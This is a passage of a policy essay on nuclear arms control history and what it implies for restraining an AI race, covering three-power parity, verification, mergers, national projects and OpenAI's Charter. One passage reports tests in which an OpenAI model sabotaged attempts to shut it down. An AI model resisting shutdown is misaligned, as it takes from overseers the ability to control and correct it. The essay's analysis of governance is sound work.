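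The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and keep a permanent watch outside one missile factory. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, and New START, in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. Both START treaties also included inspections.

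According to Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted arsenals of similar size and could largely ignore everyone else's. During the Cold War each built more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, while no other state had more than the low hundreds. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) adds that US-Soviet arms treaties could include complex rules because only two parties had to agree and because the rules covered peacetime stocks, not use in war.

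### Agreements among several powers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, the ships that dominated naval warfare. The treaty fixed the total tonnages of these ships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 and stopped most new construction for ten years. The navies scrapped dozens of ships, but then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers, but only for the three largest navies. Japanese naval leaders resented their lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

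The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, and more than 100 other countries later joined. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The negotiators had also hoped to ban underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, so the treaty left underground tests out. Each country carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

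The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, on a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members give up the option of building them and accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 190 states have joined, though France and China, two of the five, did not do so until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 2018, nine states had nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

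| Agreement | Parties | Terms | Main means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | Unequal ratios | Observation and spying | Limited battleships until the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3, later more than 100 | Equal | Each party's own instruments | Lasted for decades, but testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 190 | Unequal | International inspections of states without nuclear weapons | Lasted for decades, with few new nuclear powers |
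| SALT I, 1972 | 2 | Unequal launchers, rough overall parity | Satellites | Froze launchers while warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Equal, at zero | Inspections | Removed a class of missiles, ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 2, later 5 | Equal for the two largest powers | Inspections | Large cuts, expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 2 | Equal | Inspections until 2020 | Further cuts, expired in 2026 |

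START I gained three parties when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three gave up the missiles, but the treaty did not take effect until late 1994.

### Why three powers cannot all match the other two

Two rivals can both have parity if their forces are equal, but three rivals can't if each wants to match the other two combined. Let their forces be A, B and C. The first state wants A to be at least B + C, and the second wants B to be at least A + C. Adding these conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is impossible if C is above zero. So no two of the three can both get what they want while the third has any weapons.

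A Hudson Institute analysis starts with the United States, Russia and China each at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the New START limit. American planners might want 3,100, to equal Russia and China together, and Russian planners would probably want the same number. If each state keeps matching the combined force its two rivals had in the previous round, all three forces double every round.

| Round | Force each state has | Combined force of its two rivals |
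|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 6,200 |
| 3 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

The problem was easy to overlook while the third power was small. If Russia has 1,550 weapons and China has 100, the United States needs 1,650 to match both, and Russia might tolerate a gap of 6%. If China also has 1,550, the United States needs 3,100, and Russia is much less likely to tolerate a gap of 100%.

States with more modest aims can all be satisfied at once. If each of N states wants at least a fraction f of its rivals' combined force, this is possible as long as f is no more than 1/(N − 1). With three states the limit is one-half, so all three can be satisfied if each wants only to equal each rival separately. With five states the limit is one-quarter.

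Planners may also care more about being able to retaliate after a surprise attack than about matching rivals. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that this would take 400 surviving weapons. The Hudson Institute points out that a country with two large rivals would need 800, or it would have nothing left to deter the second after retaliating against the first. This doesn't have to cause an endless race, because if each of the three states could keep 800 weapons safe on submarines, it could retaliate against both rivals however many weapons they had. But submarines have to return to port, where an enemy can attack them. And a state that instead targets its rivals' missiles needs more weapons whenever they build more.

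Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, argue that the United States should match Russia and China combined, because the two are partners who might act together. If Russia and China trusted each other completely, they would need to match only the United States, and the problem would again have two sides. A US force of 3,100 weapons could then balance 1,550 in each of the other two countries. The Hudson Institute thinks it close to fantasy that either would accept half as many weapons as the United States. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States could load one to two thousand reserve warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers, but China and Russia would then feel pressure to respond.

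### How China's absence affected the two-power treaties

The INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from a class of missiles that China was free to build. In 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The United States left in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but President Trump had also called it unacceptable for Russia and China to build such weapons while the United States did not.

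China's build-up weakened the case for New START. By late 2023 the US government put China's stockpile at around 500 warheads, and the Pentagon forecast 1,500 by 2035, according to *The Three Bomb Problem* in the London Review of Books. Lowther and Cimbala argue that a treaty with Russia alone would leave the United States much weaker than its two rivals together. Russia also did much to undermine the treaty. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to observe the numerical limits.

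New START expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. The wish to include China thus helped to end the agreement between the United States and Russia before a replacement existed.

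*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After six months, the United States was still unwilling to hold talks under current conditions, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. Xi didn't repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may leave a little more room for talks.

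At the end of 2026, no treaty limits the size of the three largest nuclear arsenals, and nobody is negotiating one. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have held regular talks since 2010 without tangible results. The Arms Control Association proposes that all five freeze their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would avoid the parity problem, because no state would have to match the others, but it would keep China behind unless a later agreement changed the limits.

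### How much does the number of powers explain?

The number of parties can't explain why the same two powers sometimes reached agreement and sometimes didn't. The United States and the Soviet Union went more than 25 years after 1945 without agreeing to limit their arsenals. Britain and Germany failed to negotiate an end to their naval race before the First World War. India and Pakistan have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, although they exchange lists of nuclear sites every year.

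Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is verification. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. Suppose an agreement saves two states a total of 10 units by avoiding an arms race, and the monitoring state can offer the other up to that amount for complying. A state that cheats spends 1 unit to arm in secret and has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 40 units more to it than getting caught. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected gain is 2.6 units (0.9 × 0.1 × 40 − 1). It loses the 10-unit reward if monitors catch it, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes visible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat of losing that reward deters cheating if monitors have at least a 21% chance of catching it.

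If the weapon is worth 80 instead of 40, they need at least a 65% chance. Satellites and spies might be good enough for a weapon worth 40, but one worth 80 might require inspectors, who would also learn where the weapons are and how to attack them. The state may then refuse inspection, which would prevent an agreement. So the more valuable the weapon, the harder it is to agree on adequate verification. Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that small arsenals make this problem worse. Locating ten missiles does little to help an attacker if the state has 1,000, but it exposes half the force if the state has only 20.

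This theory fits the Washington treaty well. The five navies could track battleship construction without inspectors, so they could agree to limit it. Comprehensive limits on weapons failed in the same period because France insisted on inspections and Britain feared that they would reveal its weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor alone, and the INF Treaty was a rare case in which both sides judged the risk of inspections acceptable.

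A treaty with many members can still have strict checks. The treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe from 1990 had more than 20 parties and verification similar to nuclear treaties, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But members of large treaties may be reluctant to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member.

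Political relations seem to explain the timing of agreements better than the number of parties does. The Washington naval limits ended as Japan turned to expansion in Asia, and the war in Ukraine did much to end New START. Sceptics such as the strategist Colin Gray went further, arguing that arms control fails whenever it is needed because hostile states won't give up weapons they need for their goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which follows Gray, adds that the United States tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

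Vaynman's explanation leaves more room for agreements between enemies. If a state is sure that its rival will cheat, no deal is worth the trouble. Political upheaval can weaken that certainty, and a deal with strict monitoring then becomes worth the risk. In 1987, American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were trying to make sense of Reagan's political troubles. The two countries signed the INF Treaty that December.

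Some long-lived treaties among many countries required little of the strongest states, so their survival is only limited evidence that arms control can work among several powers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let these states keep testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their weapons. Barrett's work on environmental treaties predicts the same pattern. Scharre and Lamberth likewise find that weapons bans on the Moon and in Antarctica succeeded because weapons there had little military value.

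The number of parties still matters in some ways. Parity is possible between two powers but may not be among three, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that agreements are more feasible when fewer countries need to join. They also find that simple bans, such as "no gas", usually do better than complex rules, with the two-power treaties among the exceptions. But the sample is too small to separate the effect of having only two parties from other causes. The main two-power treaties also limited the most valuable weapons and were between states with the best satellites.

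### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because past failures show what to avoid. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would eventually have handed its nuclear weapons programme to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that froze the leader's advantage could fail for the same reason.

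The most obvious difference from nuclear arms control is that private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons and can promise to dismantle them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules. A treaty between the United States and China would have only two parties, but each government would first have to control its own companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) therefore treats the competition as two races, one among about five companies and one between two superpowers, and proposes a separate agreement for each. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI development already spans too many firms and countries to control and that governments should concentrate on norms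 for responsible behaviour.

The three-power problem arises in nuclear arms control because two enemies can attack together, so their arsenals add up. It doesn't carry over directly to AI, because a developer racing to build the best model worries mainly about its strongest rival. Equal capability can satisfy any number of developers if they only want to avoid falling behind, but no outcome satisfies even two if each insists on being ahead. The nuclear problem would apply to AI if lagging developers pooled their chips and research, or if states compared the total computing power available to rival militaries.

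AI also changes faster than most weapons. SALT limited launchers just as engineers were learning to put several warheads, sometimes ten or more, on one missile. A cap on computing power would face the same difficulty. If better algorithms doubled what a developer could do with the same computing power each year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much after three years as when it was set. The cap would therefore need regular revision, which is easier between two parties than among twenty.

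Counting is harder too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley explains that they contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI data centres fall in between, because they are easy to find but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Hatz reports that some researchers think inspections could work if they concentrated on chips.

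Daley warns that better monitoring may not solve the problem, because an inspector with good AI tools could use even limited records to work out how a laboratory trains its models. The laboratory would then want to reveal less, and the other side would be less certain that the laboratory was complying and would demand more access. To ease this tension, Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China only to declare large training runs and let monitors observe them. Each would get warning of the other's progress without having to slow down. Such an agreement is much weaker than restraint, but it might give both sides the information that restraint would require.

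Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits altogether. They argue that nobody can count and cap a general-purpose technology, and that American companies would obey a treaty while China cheated, as Germany did after the First World War and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They would deny China advanced chips and develop AI as quickly as possible. But denying chips also requires tracing them, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how easily buyers evade the current controls. They make a stronger case against relying on trust than for the claim that verification is impossible.

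Dodge and Hochberg agree with Ferguson that being behind gives China a reason to want limits. Ferguson sees this as an opportunity, because the Soviet Union refused to negotiate until it had caught up, whereas China has reason to fear what the United States might do with its lead. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should refuse limits, since they would slow the leader while the laggard caught up. According to Daley, a leader would refuse even to give warning of its training runs if it expected its lead to become permanent, because warning would help only its rival. A leader that expected its lead to be temporary might want to know what its rival was doing as well.

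That calculation leaves out the danger that the leader's own AI systems pose to the leader. A government that builds more missiles mainly endangers other countries, so nuclear powers mostly lacked this reason for restraint. The reason only persuades those who believe in the danger, and Hatz notes that governments have no agreed view of AI's risks comparable to their view of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

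Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, but they treat this mainly as a reason to keep the technology from spreading. If developers can't reliably control their own models, those models could harm the United States even if China never gets them.

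## Would mergers or new entrants make holding back easier?

Unlike nuclear powers, AI developers can merge, and new ones can appear. Consolidation, a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, leaves fewer parties to bring into an agreement, but also fewer rivals who might notice a mistake or resist an abuse of power. New entrants have roughly the opposite effects, but they matter much more at the frontier than behind it.

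### The case for fewer developers

If developers inspect one another directly, mergers that reduce their number from five to three would cut the number of pairs from ten to three. The reduction is smaller if they all use one outside inspector, who would have three companies to visit instead of five.

Consolidation can also make a developer bear more of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, each of five developers gains 3 by speeding up and causes a total harm of 4, split equally among the five. If two of them merge, the new company bears 1.6 of the harm from speeding up each of its halves, so it still gains a net 1.4 from each. If four merge, the new company bears 3.2, more than the gain of 3, so it slows down without any agreement. A company would need more than three-quarters of the industry for this to happen, so an ordinary merger between two rivals wouldn't be enough. The argument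 also applies only to harms that grow with a company's size, such as lost profits.

Rivals that merge also stop competing with each other for commercial leadership. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with three racing labs and 53% with two. But the two-lab case leaves out the third lab's chips, which a merged company would keep. Doubling a lab's research computing power speeds up its progress by about 40% in the model, so a real merger might reduce the danger less than those figures suggest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed and still find that fewer firms are safer. Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

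The effect of a merger on restraint depends largely on which developers merge. In the model by Compte and colleagues, three price-fixing firms with 40 units of capacity each and 100 customers between them can sustain a cartel if their discount factor, the weight they give to future profits, is at least 0.33. If two of the firms merge, the minimum rises to 0.67, because the merged firm has little to fear from its one smaller rival. If the firms instead start with capacities of 60, 40 and 20 and the two smaller ones merge, the minimum stays at 0.50. A leading AI developer that buys a rival's chips could therefore become harder to hold to an agreement, while a merger between laggards would not have this effect.

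### Public stakes and joint projects

A merger among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably face a legal challenge, since American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Governments could instead take stakes in several companies at once. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership. A month later, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

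An investor with the same stake in every developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so it has less reason to want a race. But a 5% shareholder can't force a company to slow down. If the investor were a government, the stake would also give it a financial interest in the industry's growth, which could make it less willing to regulate.

Full public control would solve the first problem. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that every major technological revolution produces such calls, always on similar grounds. That history is a reason to examine these proposals closely, but it doesn't settle whether a danger shared by all developers makes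 AI different from earlier technologies.

Several governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable and feasible this would be, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty. One possible model is Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The researcher Rose Hadshar discussed this approach on a Forethought podcast. It treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project, and it might suit a US-led coalition because members could have unequal votes and still share the service. Unless China joined, however, the project would be a larger version of a national one.

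### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Consolidation could also happen without a merger if one developer stopped competing to help another. OpenAI promised to do this in its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was that the last stage of development might become a race without enough time for safety.

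OpenAI's promise would remove a competitor at the point where racing is likely to be most dangerous. It could also reward caution, because a reckless project would not qualify for help. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily conclude that the rival fell short on either. The promise also doesn't cover cases where two developers are about equally advanced, as the leading American companies often are. If the safety condition were weak, rivals might race harder to become the project that OpenAI assists.

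The promise formally survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The company's new for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general approved the restructuring on the condition that this corporation use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the corporation to publish the Charter as a description of those principles.

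Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It adds that the promise doesn't legally bind the corporation because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general could sue OpenAI for breaking its agreements with them, but they would probably struggle to show that a particular rival had met the Charter's conditions, since the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

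OpenAI has since emphasised other commitments. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* that don't include the promise. He does expect periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) interpreted the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work. The Charter was still on its website in August.

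The nonprofit that controls the corporation could insist on the promise. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. A developer planning for the last stage of the race would therefore be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

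### Should the West have only one project?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and her colleague Tom Davidson write that a single project would end racing between Western companies, though teams within it might still compete. But they doubt that the benefit would be large, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition can even improve safety when companies examine one another's products, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell to customers who can recognise a safer model.

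Their main worry is concentrated power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best AI systems to itself, since competition would not force it to sell them. It would also work more closely with the government, which would remove a check on both. Someone inside might find it easier to give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme possibility, in which the first project to build AGI gradually becomes the world's government in practice.

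Merging developers into a single project could improve or weaken security. The project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with greater effort. If it were much larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than they had in total.

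Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the misalignment risk were 10%, the project would remove only 2 points and so increase the total danger. If it were 30%, the project would remove 6 points and reduce the total.

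Some critics of a single project expect it to suffer from bureaucracy and less innovation, which they treat mainly as a threat to the American lead. Someone who wants restraint might count this as an advantage, because slower progress is what restraint is meant to achieve, as long as China doesn't use the time to get ahead. Having separate projects also creates more chances for one of them to build something dangerous. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The true difference is probably smaller, because the five would use similar methods and could all succeed or fail together.

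Some of these benefits are possible without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that separate companies could need approval from a central body before training much more capable AI. Alternatively, a central project could train and test the largest models, then share slightly weaker ones with companies that compete to sell them. They also argue that a single project isn't inevitable. Rising costs make fewer projects more likely, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

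### One judgement instead of several

Bostrom and colleagues' work on the unilateralist's curse can be used to compare a single project with separate developers. In their main example, one agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial. The table applies that 16% chance to the decision whether to train a model that is too dangerous, assuming that developers err independently.

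| Who decides | Chance of wrongly going ahead |
|---|---|
| Any of five developers can go ahead alone | 58% |
| One merged project decides for everyone | 16% |
| Five developers hold a binding majority vote | 3% |

The merged project does much better than five developers acting alone but worse than five that vote. A common rule on what developers may train could therefore prevent more mistakes than a merger, because it keeps several independent judgements and combines them. If the merged project polled its own teams, their judgements would be less independent because the teams would share managers, tests and data. Five separate companies would also lose this independence if they all relied on the same misleading test.

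A single project could also be too cautious and hold back something safe and valuable. Customers couldn't turn to anyone else, and outsiders would have no results from a rival to show that the caution was unnecessary.

### Two national projects

The strongest argument for a single Western project, where China is concerned, is that it could pool American chips, extend the lead and then use the extra time to slow down. Suppose that three equal American developers merge and that China's leading developer had been progressing as fast as each of them. Under Gan's assumption that progress rises with the square root of research computing power, the merged project would progress about 1.7 times as fast as each developer did alone. In six months it would add more than four months to the American lead.

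China could respond by merging its own developers. If four equal Chinese developers pooled their chips, they would double their speed and cut the American lead by one to two months over the same period. Hadshar and Davidson think a Western project would prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the models. It might also provoke China to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. They add that a government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even when its lead was large enough to allow it.

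Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the same process as a security dilemma, in which each country treats the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds with investment of its own. A national project would be an unusually visible investment of this kind.

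In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostility can cancel the benefit of having fewer developers. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, a measure of how much each minds a rival's success. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Companies' staff often move between rivals and may not much mind which one succeeds. Governments that see each other as military threats could easily mind two or three times as much as companies do.

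Two national projects would still be easier to bring into negotiations than twenty companies, because each government would already control its developers. Otherwise, it would have to manage them before it could promise anything. National projects might therefore make an agreement more effective if both governments wanted one, but more urgent and harder to reach if they didn't.

### How restraint attracts newcomers

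When the leaders slow down, a company that had thought it was too late to compete may decide to enter. Suppose three developers are tied in a race for a prize worth 100, and a newcomer would finish 12 months after them. With Gan's illustrative value for a month's head start, the newcomer has a 12% chance of winning. Its chance rises to about 18% if the three delay by six months, and to 25%, the same as theirs, if they delay by a year. A newcomer that had to spend 15 to enter would stay out with no delay but enter with either delay.

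Cartels have the same problem when high prices attract new producers. An AI agreement could reduce it by applying to any developer that reaches the frontier, including those that don't exist yet. If the rule delayed the newcomer as much as everyone else, the newcomer's chance would stay at 12%. A rule that capped only the strongest models would let the newcomer catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Either rule would need the force of law, because a company planning to enter has no reason to sign a voluntary agreement.

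Restraint can also make entry harder. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model partly to improve the security of the model's weights. The delay gives followers at least six weeks to catch up, but it may also stop one of them from doing so by stealing the weights.

### Entry at the frontier and behind it

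Reaching the frontier is getting more expensive, but reaching a given level of capability is getting much cheaper. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

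That second figure measures the cost of using models, not training them. Some of the same improvements make training cheaper, but probably by less. The table compares two rates of cost decline for a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion today.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the frontier | $1 billion | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Match today's frontier if the cost falls threefold a year | $1 billion | $330 million | $110 million |
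| Match today's frontier if the cost falls 13-fold a year | $1 billion | $77 million | $6 million |

At either rate, the number of companies that can afford to build a frontier model shrinks, while the number that can afford to match an old one grows. If the leaders stop, however, building a frontier model costs the same as matching an old one, and more companies can afford it each month. A long pause is therefore much more exposed to new entrants than a short one.

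Recent entrants have mostly been behind the frontier. Amazon released Ergo, a model with open weights, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it very large but doesn't put it at the frontier.

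A model like Ergo introduces no new level of danger and doesn't need to be covered by an agreement among the leaders, but its maker, Amazon, might. Amazon has far more money and computing power than most newcomers, so it could plausibly move towards the frontier if the leaders paused for a year. The boundary between the two kinds of entry can also shift within weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within reach of the best closed models in October before those models pulled ahead again.

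Cheap models behind the frontier can make the leaders race more or less hard, depending on which profits they threaten. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%. If cheap rivals halved the ordinary business that every lab keeps whoever wins, this threshold would rise to about 10.8%, because each lab would have less to lose and would care relatively more about the prize. If they instead halved the prize for being first, the threshold would fall to about 5.8%. Arbel and Tokson see signs of the second effect, since many customers switch between models according to cost and convenience. But a leader with falling revenue from its older models might also feel pressure to release a better one sooner.

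### When followers learn from the leaders

Newcomers can build on what other developers have already discovered. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Arbel and Tokson report that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models so they could train their own models on them.

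A leader can help its followers just by showing that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but competitors learned from its success where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that speeding up often helps rivals keep pace.

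This supports the idea that a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too. But examples of fast copying are easier to find than discoveries that nobody managed to copy. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because success depends on factories and practical know-how. They also think o1 shifted the competition towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves.

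Open weights also weaken restraint because nobody can recall them. Even if every leader stops publishing during a pause, newcomers can keep building on the last published model. An agreement that relies on followers having nothing to copy would therefore have to start before anyone published a model near the danger point.

### Can a cautious newcomer lower the risk?

Some developers entered the race to make it safer. OpenAI's Charter says the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. On this view, a cautious developer at the frontier can study the most powerful AI systems, set an example, and perhaps build AGI before someone more reckless does.

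The record so far gives the idea mixed support at best. OpenAI took the lead from Google and then showed competitors what to copy. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk later started xAI, so one safety-minded entry contributed to there being at least three American developers. Some of Anthropic's practices have spread to competitors, and Anthropic is the only leading developer to have announced a dated delay. Nobody knows how fast Google and the Chinese developers would have moved without these companies, so we can't tell from the record whether the world would have been safer if they had never been founded.

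A newcomer's caution may also fade under competitive pressure. *OpenAI Report Card* states that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, though the page is hostile to the company. OpenAI has also changed its view of consolidation. In 2018 it promised to step aside for a safe rival. By November 2026, it was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." According to Euronews, Altman had compared AGI to a ring of power earlier that year and written that the solution was "for no one to have the ring." This is a serious argument against consolidation, but also a convenient one for a company that might otherwise have to stop competing.

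Gan's results suggest that a very cautious newcomer would do little for restraint. When two labs are racing, adding a third that does almost no capability research raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 57%. The third lab's caution helps only in comparison with a third lab that races, which would raise the probability to 75%. If each lab's hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs, adding the cautious lab makes almost no difference, because the other two soon leave it behind and compete as if it weren't there.

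Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that cautious public entry can help in some circumstances. A government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to take more care. UChicago Harris notes that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. The group's conclusion differs from Gan's because its model ties the danger to whoever reaches AGI first, so a careful project makes the world safer whenever it wins. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger, whoever wins.

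Suppose a private winner's AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a public project's AI a 10% chance. If the public project has a 20% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to 26%. But if the extra competition makes private companies less careful and their AI's risk rises to 35%, the overall risk returns to 30%. A public project should help most if it has a fair chance of winning and takes staff and chips from existing companies instead of adding to the total. However, it will find it harder to stay cautious if it has to move faster to keep up.

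### When each change helps or hurts restraint

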